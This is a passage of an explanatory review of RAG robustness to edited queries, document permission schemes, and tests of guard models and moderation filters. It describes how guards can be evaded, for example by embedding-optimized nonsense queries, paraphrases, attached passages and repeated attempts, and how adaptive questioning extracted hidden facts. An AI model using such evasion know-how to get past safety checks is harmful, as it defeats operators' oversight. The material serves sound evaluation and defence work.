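*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) measured how much ordinary changes to a question affect the search and the answer. The researchers used three sets of questions: Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google; HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia passage; and BioASQ, a biomedical set. The collections they searched held between 2.7 and 14.9 million passages.

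The researchers edited each question in five ways and made five versions of it for each kind of edit. GPT-4o rewrote the question in a more formal tone, padded it with redundant information, or made it ambiguous. For the other two kinds, a program added typos to 10% or 25% of the words, using neighbouring keys on the keyboard.

The experiments used two dense retrievers, BGE and Contriever, and two versions of BM25. BM25 is a keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the share of relevant passages that BGE and the simpler version of BM25 placed in their first five results.

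| Edit | BGE, Google questions | BM25, Google questions | BGE, biomedical | BM25, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 35.9% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Formal tone | 61.7% | 32.8% | 34.8% | 37.9% |
| Redundant information | 55.1% | 23.6% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| Ambiguity | 51.6% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 33.4% |
| Typos in 10% of words | 50.0% | 25.9% | 30.4% | 35.9% |
| Typos in 25% of words | 34.4% | 17.1% | 27.8% | 29.9% |

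A formal tone did little harm to BGE, but typos in a quarter of the words cut its recall on the Google questions by nearly half. Redundant information hurt BM25 much more than BGE, probably because every added word can match some irrelevant document.

The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that keyword search handles typos better than dense retrieval. On the Google questions, typos in 10% of the words lowered recall by 10 percentage points for BM25 and 15 for BGE, but BM25 lost a larger share of its recall (28% against 23%) because it started much lower. On the biomedical questions, BM25 lost more by both measures. It had a small advantage by both only on HotpotQA. An operator worried about typos would do better to compare the two methods on her own documents, along with a retriever trained on misspelled queries.

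Some of the losses are reasonable, because a vaguer question can call for different documents. The ambiguous versions might replace "rapper" with "artist", for example. The formal rewrites and the typos are fairer tests because they don't change the meaning.

The size of the shift in the embedding was a poor predictor of how much recall fell. Adding redundant information moved the questions furthest from the originals, as measured by a separate encoder, but ambiguity and heavy typos often reduced recall more. This fits the geometry of retrieval, since an edit does harm only if it moves the query toward a competing document and away from the right one. The questions GPT-4o rewrote also had lower perplexity than the originals, so a filter that looks for unnatural text would probably not have flagged them.

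### From lost documents to wrong answers

Worse search results don't always lead to a worse answer, because the language model may be able to answer without the documents. The model may also misinterpret an edited question even when it has the right document. To separate these effects, the researchers tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with no documents, with only the correct documents, and with the documents the retriever found. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected phrase.

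Typos made the models' answers much worse when the models had no documents. Giving them the correct documents mostly fixed this, especially when only 10% of the words had typos. So a chatbot that answers a misspelled question wrongly has probably received the wrong documents. On the Google questions, better search results went with better answers.

On the biomedical questions, redundant and ambiguous wording caused large drops in answer quality even where dense retrieval had changed little. The researchers compared the changes question by question for one pair of models, BGE and Llama 3.1 8B. With redundant wording, the change in the final answer correlated at 0.05 with the change in retrieval and at 0.35 with the change in Llama's answer when it was given the correct documents. With typos in a quarter of the words, the two correlations were 0.23 and 0.12. These correlations are all weak,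 but they suggest that a better retriever would help more with typos than with redundant wording.

The experiments left out reranking models and used the retrievers without further training, so the edits might do less harm to a well-tuned system. Imperfect retrieval lowered accuracy even when the questions were unedited. On the biomedical set, Llama answered 71% of questions correctly when given the correct documents and 61% when given the documents BGE retrieved.

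Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a larger test in *RARE*, with 48,322 machine-written questions based on about 400 reports on finance, economics and policy. They edited the questions by adding typos and irrelevant text, substituting synonyms and changing the grammar. They also altered the documents by removing the answer or by translating the text into another language and back, which changes the wording but keeps the facts.

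The standard for a robust answer depends on whether the language model can answer the question without documents. If it can, it should give the same answer whatever the retriever supplies. If it can't, it should answer correctly when the documents contain the answer and otherwise respond that it doesn't have the information. The score for edited questions is the share of edited versions whose answers meet this standard while the correct document stays fixed. A model that meets it on three of four versions scores 0.75.

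Because the correct document stays fixed, this score measures only how the language model copes with an edited question, not whether a retriever would still have found the document. The systems were least robust when the documents changed, whatever the size or design of the language model. That makes retrieval errors more worrying, since an edited query can change which documents are retrieved. Zeng and colleagues also found that the systems were less robust on questions requiring several facts than on questions requiring one. In a live search, these questions are also more vulnerable because the retriever may need to find several documents. If an edited query has an 80% chance of finding each of two necessary documents, and the chances are independent, it finds both only 64% of the time.

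### Losing a document and steering toward one

These tests measure how often an edit pushes the right document out of the top k results. Using an edit to retrieve a particular other document is much harder, and the tests don't show that anyone can do it. The right document drops out if any k others rank above it, but a chosen document appears only if the edit raises it above nearly all the rest. A random typo would seldom do this in a collection of several million passages. Someone who can try many edits and inspect the results has a better chance.

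People who want to steer a search can also add a document to the collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks by the point at which the attacker first intervenes. In 42 of them, the attacker plants material in the collection before anyone searches it. Only five concern the search itself, and two of those involve tampering with the retriever instead of the query. These counts reflect what researchers choose to study, which may differ from what attackers do. But planting a document has an advantage for an attacker because it can affect other people's searches, while an edited query normally affects only the person who submits it.

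A drop in recall from 65% to 50% means more missing or wrong answers. The study didn't measure how often confidential documents appear, because it counted the relevant passages that went missing and not the ones that replaced them. Without permission checks, some of the replacements may be restricted, but so may some of the results for an unedited query. If a third of a collection is off limits to a user and those documents are as likely to match as any others, an unedited query that returns five documents would include at least one restricted document about 87% of the time.

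### When the guard model and the retriever disagree

Many chatbots run a guard model on the user's query before they search. The guard model judges the text, while the retriever uses an embedding from a different model, so the two can reach conflicting results. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) found in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* that a guard model can allow a query whose embedding retrieves what a blocked query would have. These queries were visible nonsense, so a moderator who opened the search log would notice them at once.

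This problem differs from the invisible characters and plausible typos discussed earlier. It still matters for automated systems, where often nobody reads a query before the search runs. A guard model that approves a query has checked only the query. The operator can also have it check the retrieved documents and the chatbot's answer, which contain readable text whatever the query looks like. These extra checks add processing time and more chances of a false positive. For confidential documents, a permission check is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on judging the query.

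### Four ways to restrict documents

A retriever ranks documents by relevance, so a confidential document can rank highly. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), Arceo and Narsing tested a system that several organisations shared. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of their probes returned another organisation's data.

The operator can build a separate index for each group of users, so that a search by one group never touches another group's documents. This is easy to understand and check, but it becomes awkward when groups overlap, because the operator has to put a document that ten groups may read into ten indexes and update or delete every copy. The system must also choose the index from the user's login. If it chose based on the content of the question, an edit to the question could send the search to the wrong index.

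All the documents can share an index if each passage has a label showing who may read it. The database then applies the user's permissions during the search. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, concludes that early checks like this are much safer than late ones. It cites an experiment in which database-level permissions reduced leaks between organisations from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If both figures come from the same number of queries, the difference is two leaks, which could be luck. The better reason to expect zero is that the database excludes restricted passages by rule.

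The rule works only if documents are labelled correctly. In an experiment with 192 documents, Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open. The language model then copied restricted text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Hiding unlabelled documents would avoid this, but users would lose access to some they are entitled to read.

The system can instead search everything and then discard the documents the user isn't allowed to read. *RAG Authorization*, the documentation of the open-source permissions program OpenFGA, describes two ways to do this. The system can check each retrieved document in turn, or it can get a list of all the documents the user is allowed to read and keep only the retrieved documents on that list. Either way, it passes only the remaining documents to the language model.

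The survey is much more critical of late checks. It cites a 2026 experiment by Namboothiri in which systems that searched first and checked permissions afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of base queries. This figure probably counts queries for which restricted passages entered the list of candidates, since a working check would have removed those passages before the language model used them. That is a smaller risk than a chatbot repeating the text in its answer, but a reranking model, a log or a cache may still handle the candidates before the check and then hold text that the user is not allowed to read. The percentage must also depend heavily on how much of the collection was restricted.

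A language model can also use a description of the user's role to decide whether to allow a question. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for companies whose roles change often. The system checks the question, adds the role to the search query, compares the answer with the retrieved documents, and checks whether the answer suits the role.

To avoid using private data, the test used 603 descriptions of spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where wizards, clerics and other characters may each use only certain spells. The 389 test questions were written with the help of GPT-4o, and the system should have blocked 261 of them and answered 128. The learned filter's F1 score ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across four language models. A static filter, which compared the user's role with the labels on each spell, scored 0.93 to 0.94.

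The gap between the two filters is larger than it appears from the F1 scores. With the best model, the learned filter caught 91% of the questions it should have blocked and let through about 23, while the static filter caught 98% and let through about five. Both systems also wrongly refused roughly 30 to 35 of the 128 permitted questions, so the learned filter let through more forbidden questions without noticeably reducing wrongful refusals.

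Most of the errors with the static filter came from other parts of the system. Sometimes a minimum similarity of 0.5 excluded a document that the user was allowed to read. At other times the language model answered a forbidden question from its general knowledge of the game. A model is much less likely to know a company's private documents from its training, so the static filter would probably leak less at a company than in this test.

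For edited queries, the main difference is that a learned filter reads the question, while the static filter in ARBITER compares only the role and the label, neither of which the question can alter. A rewording or typo can therefore change the learned filter's decision, just as it can change a moderation classifier's. In another study in the survey, a filter for confidential projects was similarly sensitive to wording, catching only 74% of the questions it should have when users left out the project's name.

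### Can an edit grant access?

Phil Windley argues in *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) that fixed rules outside the language model should determine who may read what, and that the system should apply them before it searches. In his view, language models can help people write and review those rules, but people remain responsible for what the rules are meant to achieve.

Let A(u) be the set of documents that user u may read. The search ranks only the documents in A(u) and returns the best k, so an edit to the query can change the order of the permitted documents but can't add a restricted one, however far the embedding moves. This guarantee is stronger than any in the section on thresholds because it doesn't depend on the encoder, the margin or the number of attempts. It does require that the system has the right identity for the user, that the labels are right, and that no restricted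 text reaches the user by another route.

The first condition often fails when AI agents search on people's behalf. Okta's *Agentic RAG architecture*, guidance from a company that sells login software, warns against giving a chain of agents one shared account, because each agent then has every permission that any of them needs. A check before the search would work as designed, but it would check the shared account's permissions instead of the user's. If a club member's question was searched through an account that could also read the committee's files, a typo could again bring up the draft budget.

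*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting permissions at several levels, including which tools an agent has, what it may do with them, how much data it gets back, and how much authority it can pass to another agent. The paper also describes a newer approach that derives an agent's permissions from the wording of its task. This can be more precise than a fixed role, but the paper warns that a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. Because these permissions depend on the text, the limits are no longer guaranteed to hold when someone edits it.

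The second condition fails when a label is missing, wrong or out of date. If the committee's secretary uploads the draft budget as a public document, every member can retrieve it with an unedited query. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a study in which defences remained vulnerable after random errors in 5% to 10% of the labels. Splitting documents into passages can also introduce errors, because each passage needs its document's label.

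Several features of a RAG system can break the third condition. Some systems follow links from retrieved passages to related ones, and a permitted page may link to a restricted one. One defence Xu and colleagues describe therefore checks permissions at every link. A semantic cache creates a similar problem if it stores an answer based on restricted documents and later gives it to someone without access. The operator can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each set of permissions. The language model may also have learned restricted information in training, as it had with the spells.

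Even when all three conditions hold, an edited query can produce a bad answer from permitted documents. The magnesium page can still drop out of the results, and the member may then treat her tomatoes for the wrong problem. Permission checks also don't protect against a planted document that everybody may read or harmful material in an open collection. An edited query for such material can still get past the guard model and retrieve it.

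A user with legitimate access may also extract more than the operator intended. Liu and colleagues tested documents that users could ask about but not quote. A filter removed any run of eight words that matched the source. It stopped all long verbatim copying, but an attacker who adapted each question to the previous replies recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one language model after three questions, compared with 3.3% after one. Only 16 of the 118 papers in the survey considered an attacker who was already authorized to use the system.

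## What tests of moderation and guard models have measured

A permission check can guarantee that an edited query never returns a restricted document. Moderation classifiers and guard models judge the text itself, and for most edits nobody can guarantee that the edited text won't get past them, so operators depend on tests. The results depend heavily on what the testers count.

### Five scores for one filter

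Suppose the owner of the gardening forum runs her chess filter on 100 old posts, then misspells one word in each post and runs the filter again.

| Posts | Blocked both times | Blocked only before the edit | Blocked only after the edit | Released both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (20) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gardening (80) | 3 | 1 | 5 | 71 |

Before the edits, the filter missed 5 of the 20 chess posts, a false negative rate of 25%. Afterwards it missed 8, or 40%. It wrongly blocked 4 of the 80 gardening posts before the edits, a false positive rate of 5%, and 8 afterwards, or 10%. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, fell from 91% to 84%. Of the 15 chess posts originally blocked, 5 got through after editing, an attack success rate of 33%. The verdict changed for 13% of all posts, which is the label flip rate.

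Each figure can mislead on its own. The attack success rate leaves out the five chess posts that the filter missed before the edit. A filter that catches only one chess post in 20, and still catches it after the edit, has an attack success rate of 0%. The false negative rate reflects a net rise of only three missed posts, because the filter missed five it had caught before but caught two it had missed. The label flip rate counts corrections along with errors, and 3 of the 13 flips were corrections. A filter that released every post would have no flips and no false positives, and would still be 80% accurate on these posts.

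### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. The margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop.

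Part of it comes from the mix of prompts, however. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with about 7% (10 of 145) of the new ones, and most guards are better at allowing harmless prompts than at catching harmful ones. Young's overall figures can be used to estimate how the guards did on harmful prompts alone. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

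| Guard model | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful prompts, public | Harmful prompts, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
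| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(The paper's list of sources adds up to 610 harmless prompts, but its stated total of 510 fits the reported accuracies, so these estimates use 510.)

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy halved, but the model flagged about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. For the three most accurate guards, accuracy fell by somewhere between 31 and 62 points.

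One possible explanation is that developers trained their guards on the public prompts or close copies of them (contamination). The table fits this explanation, since the guards that did best on the public prompts lost the most on the new ones. If the new prompts had simply been harder for any filter, the weaker guards should have lost more than they did.

But most of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while many of the new ones place the request in an ordinary setting and use no alarming words. A guard that had learned to recognise open requests would show the same drop even if it had never seen a test prompt. Young also acknowledges a possible bias toward attack styles he expected to work.

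Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The prompts that guards were supposed to refuse seem to include "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" and a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund, both of which many developers would want their guard to allow. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, but the rule they shared may not be the one the guards were trained on. Difficulty and disputed labels could account for much of the drop, and Young says that contamination remains unproven. Rewording the public requests would be a more direct test, because a guard that had memorised the original wording would do worse on the reworded versions.

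Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B ranks first by that standard, but it misjudged half of the harmful prompts and a third of the harmless ones. A guard that guessed at random would also rank highly, because its accuracy would be no lower on new prompts. Granite Guardian answered the prompt instead of judging it in about 11% of cases, and Nvidia's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6%.

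The instructions that testers give a guard model also affect its score. Across seven instruction templates, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by about one percentage point.

### The same query with documents attached

Young's new prompts were new requests, so they don't isolate the effect of changing the text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) kept each request the same and changed only what came with it. The researchers gave five guards each of 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages found by keyword search, as in a RAG system. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, instructed to act as guards. Harmless passages don't make a harmful request any safer, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

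Depending on the guard, 3% to 24% of verdicts changed, and the average was 10.9%. On average, 72% of these changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the false negative rate rose by about 7 percentage points. Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed most often, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse.

The researchers also had the guards judge 54,179 chatbot answers, with and without the passages beside the query. Adding the passages changed 5% to 15% of the verdicts, or 8.4% on average. The answers had no labels, so the researchers read 150 of the changed cases and found that 64% were for the worse. The guards also ranked differently by stability, with GPT-oss-20B second on queries and last on answers.

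On 1,569 harmless queries, about 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The passages mostly pushed verdicts toward "safe" for both harmful and harmless queries, much as a more lenient threshold would. Verdicts on harmful queries changed at a similar rate, 11%, but most of those changes let harmful queries through, whereas most of the changes on harmless queries prevented wrongful refusals.

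Adding a single passage changed nearly as many verdicts as adding ten, so the length of the added text doesn't explain much. Passages chosen at random also changed verdicts, and for Llama Guard 4 they did so more often than relevant ones. The researchers suggest that guard models may associate encyclopedia prose with harmless content, or may be more likely to answer "safe" when the input is complicated.

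Neither of two simple fixes worked well. Having GPT-oss-120B reason longer lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five guards on queries and for all five on answers. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on queries were for the worse. An operator can avoid the problem on queries by having the guard judge each query before the search adds anything to it and checking the documents separately.

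### The same answer in other words

Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased chatbots' answers, not users' prompts, so their results concern guards that check what a chatbot is about to say. The language model Qwen 1.5 4B wrote the answers, paraphrased each one several times and rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Six guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families then scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with the threshold at 0.5.

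An answer counted as flipped if even one of its paraphrases got the opposite verdict. This is a strict standard, because if each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of answers with ten paraphrases would count as flipped.

By this standard, 59% to 80% of the answers that a guard had scored as unsafe flipped, compared with 0.5% to 4.3% of those it had scored as safe. Even among answers that a guard had confidently scored as unsafe (0.25 or lower), 36% to 75% flipped. Several of these percentages are simple fractions, such as 50.00% and 75.00%, which suggests that some groups were small.

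Some of the flips may be correct, because the model that checked the paraphrases was not very reliable. On sentence pairs that people had rated, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning by the researchers' own standard. Stricter settings made it more accurate but rejected most of the good paraphrases. In one published example, changing "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised the guard's score from 0.21 to 0.90. These sentences differ in meaning because the second allows some people in.

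Two sets of paraphrases written and checked by hand provide cleaner evidence. Llama Guard 3 8B gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average score of 0.98, close to the 0.999 for the set's standard refusal. But after at least one user prompt, it scored the paraphrase 0.96 lower than the standard refusal. A guard can therefore score a phrase correctly nearly every time and still score it far too low in a particular conversation.

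### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos then used paraphrases to train the guards. Their consistency training needs no human labels and works in five steps.

1. Collect an answer and its paraphrases, and have the guard score each one.
2. Convert each score p to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores close to 0 and 1.
3. Check whether the values of z are skewed, meaning that they have a longer tail on one side.
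4. Choose a target score p̂ for the whole set. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th.
5. Adjust a small number of added weights to bring every score closer to the target.

For n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, the training minimises the loss

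L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The tail is on the high side, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25. The loss is the average distance from the target, (0.05 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.65) / 5 = 0.22. Training lowers the two high scores, so the guard comes to class all five paraphrases as unsafe. Using the mean would have set the target at 0.45, just below the threshold.

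The rule follows the majority of the guard's scores, whether or not they are right. If the scores were 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the target would be 0.75, and the guard would learn to disregard the two versions it had scored as suspicious. That would be correct only if the answer was safe.

The next table gives flip rates and accuracy before and after training. The accuracy figures come from BeaverTails, a set of chatbot answers with human labels.

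| Guard model | Average flip rate | Flips among answers scored unsafe | Flips among answers scored safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
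| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The average flip rate fell by more than half across the six guards, and accuracy rose in five of them. But that average weights three groups of answers equally (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe), regardless of their size. In five of the six guards, flips became more common among answers scored safe. If Llama Guard 3 8B scored more than about 90% of the answers as safe, both before and after training, the total number of flips rose.

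Another result in the paper shows that the average flip rate can be misleading. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by the same number, which makes a guard's scores less extreme but never moves a score across 0.5. Applied to ShieldGemma 9B, it changed no verdicts but cut the average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1%, only by moving answers from one group to another.

The choice of target matters because a guard model can become more consistent by becoming more lenient. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean as the target, flip rates were often even lower, but scores drifted toward "safe" and accuracy fell by about 1 point on average.

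The trained guards also had mixed results on styles they hadn't seen in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips fell among confidently unsafe answers in all six guards but rose among confidently safe answers in three, including the larger Granite Guardian, where the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

### Training on adversarial edits

In adversarial training, an older method, developers start with labeled text, search for edits that fool the classifier, give each edited text its original label and train on both versions. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) tried this on three toxicity classifiers in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, using a set of attacks they called ToxicTrap.

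| Classifier | Toxic texts caught before any edit | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 60% | 99% | 60% |
| Wikipedia comments, several kinds of toxicity | 65% | 99% | 72% |
| Tweets, offensive or hateful | 97% | 72% | 11% |

The large improvement on tweets didn't carry over to the Wikipedia comments. About four in five of the test tweets were toxic, compared with one in twenty comments, so the comments are probably closer to what a general forum receives. The attack success rate leaves out the 40% of toxic comments that the first classifier missed before anybody edited them.

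All the success rates are probably too high, because some of the edited tweets printed in the paper no longer contain the insult. Morris and colleagues had also found this weakness in earlier tests that replaced words with synonyms.

Training on one kind of attack didn't reduce the tweet classifier's performance on ordinary text. Training on five kinds lowered the attack success rate further, to 6%, but average recall across the three categories of tweet fell from 0.71 to 0.64. A forum that rarely sees adversarial edits might lose more from the lower recall than it gains from stopping more attacks.

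Results for the two training methods aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models, edits and measures. Adversarial training uses known labels, so it can correct a classifier that is consistently wrong. Consistency training can use any text that can be paraphrased well. Pinneri and Louizos tested their consistency training only on natural rewording, and they suggest combining the two methods.

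### Fixed edits and adapted ones

A defence looks stronger than it is when testers only replay edits made for a different model. Suppose a chess post can be misspelled in 100 ways, and five of them get past a forum's filter. The owner retrains the filter to catch those five, but three other misspellings now get through. If she tests only the five old ones, the attack success rate is 0%, but someone who can try all 100 on the new filter will still get the post through.

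Repeated attempts have a similar effect even when a filter has no particular blind spot. If the filter misses 1% of edits at random, the success rate in a test that tries one edit per post will be about 1%. But someone who can make 200 attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one past the filter, compared with 5% for someone whose account is locked after five.

*DecisionRobust* (2026) tested whether edits made for one model, called Jev, also work on others by replaying 10,093 edited texts unchanged on five other models. On a sample of 50 prompts from PromptShield, a test set for guard models, the edits succeeded 77.3% of the time on Jev and 13.8% to 28.0% of the time on the others. These figures count only edits that passed a check that the original label still applied. Without that check, the rate for Jev was 95.5%.

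The researchers didn't search for edits suited to the other five models, so the results don't show how those models would do against someone who did. Testing one of them with these edits alone could make it look three to six times as robust as Jev. The edits also transferred to the other models better on some tasks than on others. On questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, one of the other models failed nearly as often as Jev, 62.5% against 64.1%.

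Bespalov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by searching for new edits against each retrained classifier. But the resulting success rates of 11%, 60% and 72% don't account for an attacker who knew how the classifier had been trained and changed method in response. The classifier trained on five attacks was tested on a sixth that it hadn't seen, but that attack used many of the same kinds of edit.

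Developers can also adapt the defence to the test. The embedding-based filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) caught every example of two unfamiliar types of attack but none of the 60 examples of a third. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 reportedly caught all 60, with no false positives among 2,000 harmless prompts, but an operator wouldn't have known in advance to choose 0.03. The paper also gives most of the 60 prompts scores between 0.019 and 0.023, which are below even the new threshold, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

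In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and search for edits that get past the complete system, including any spelling correction or second filter. The results are easiest to interpret when the testers report success after different numbers of attempts, such as one, five and 100, and measure false positives at the same threshold. Adaptive tests take more work than replaying a file of old edits, but they are worth doing because Gilmer and colleagues list 18 defences as weaker than their inventors had reported.

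### What false positives cost

A guard can lower the success rate of attacks by blocking more of everything, so that rate needs to be reported with the false positive rate. Many test sets, including NoisyHate, can't be used to measure the false positive rate.

Published false positive rates for the same guard also vary widely. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 2.2%. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison of fifteen guards by the developers of one of them, Llama Guard 4's false positive rate was between 5% and 24%. The two studies used different harmless texts, and some harmless texts are much harder to recognise as harmless than others.

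The second study also shows why false negative and false positive rates should be reported together. On unaltered text, Llama Guard 4 had a false negative rate of 38% and a false positive rate of 7%. On one of two robustness sets, false negatives fell to 16% but false positives rose to 24%, so the false negative rate alone would be misleading. On the other set, the guard missed 69% of the harmful texts. In SinoGlyphBench, by contrast, disguised characters raised both error rates.

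*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards. PolyGuard-8B was one of the most balanced, with 9.6% false negatives and 9.1% false positives on prompts. If 10 prompts in 1,000 were harmful, it would catch about 9 of them and block about 90 harmless ones. The ShieldGemma guards made far more false positives than false negatives in this test. In Young's test they made far more false negatives, and the larger one missed about two thirds of the harmful prompts. Differences in prompts, instructions and thresholds must account for much of this, so operators can't assume a published error rate will hold on their own service.

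A low false positive rate may only mean that a guard seldom blocks anything. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other guards rejected one and three. The paper attributes the lower counts to more permissive rules and notes that Llama Guard was also better at rejecting attacks.

Small test sets can make a guard look better than it is. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), several models flagged none of 125 harmless queries. The 95% confidence interval still runs from 0% to 2.9%, because a guard that wrongly flagged 2.9% of queries would have a 2.5% chance of flagging none:

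(1 − 0.029)¹²⁵ ≈ 0.025.

On a service with a million harmless queries a day, 2.9% would be 29,000 wrongful refusals.

Testers can also remove the difficult cases by accident. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) discusses an image experiment in which the researchers first used the guard to select harmless images and replaced prompts that caused false positives. The guard's false positive rate on unaltered images was then 0.0% to 0.4%, which is a poor estimate of how often it would block harmless material in use.

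A guard that blocks too much can make the system it protects much less useful. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) examined groups of language models that solve problems by debating them. A general-purpose language model acting as a safety judge blocked between 17% and 54% of the harmless debates on six sets of tasks. On programming problems it blocked 51%, which lowered the system's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. The guard model Qwen3Guard-8B blocked none of the harmless debates, and the researchers' own guard blocked up to 5%.

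### From test results to live services

None of these rates shows how many edited messages get through on a live service. That number depends on how many messages are harmful, what share of those their senders edit, and how often the edits work. Suppose 1% of a million daily messages are harmful and 30% of edits succeed. Then 150 edited messages get through each day if senders edit 5% of the harmful ones, but only three if they edit 0.1%. In most tests, researchers make all the edits themselves, so the results don't show what share of harmful messages real senders edit.

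The success rate may also differ on a live service. Operators can combine several filters, limit attempts and update a model after each wave of abuse. Ordinary users may be less skilled than researchers, or may learn what works from one another. Young tested only openly available guards because the terms of commercial services restrict this kind of testing, so his results don't cover many of the filters people encounter every day.

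Companies have evidence from real traffic, but they rarely publish rates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, a monitoring system found threats that had got past the guard, and the company trained new versions on six of them. Three were unfamiliar ways of presenting a request, and three were harmful topics that the guard hadn't covered. The paper doesn't establish how often the guard missed threats, and the disguises it describes go well beyond small edits.

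An operator can't get the rate from her filter's records of blocked messages either, because they contain only the edits that failed. She would need a random sample of the messages the filter released. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and found no edited abuse, the true rate could still be as high as 0.037%, or about 370 per million.

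## Why human review misses edited text at scale

Human reviewers should be good at finding edited messages that get past a filter, because they read the text much as its intended readers do. The largest test of whether readers notice adversarial edits found that they often do, although people who design such edits often assume that nobody will.

### How often readers notice an edit

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine published methods that replace words. They used short English reviews of films and services, with edits that had changed a model's classification of the review as positive or negative. Each of the 378 participants first read five edited and five original reviews in random order. They labelled each one positive or negative, rated its clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

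Participants judged 60.33% of the edited reviews and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered. The rate for edited reviews ranged from 46.5% to 68.5% depending on the method. When participants suspected an edited review, they picked out 45% of the replaced words.

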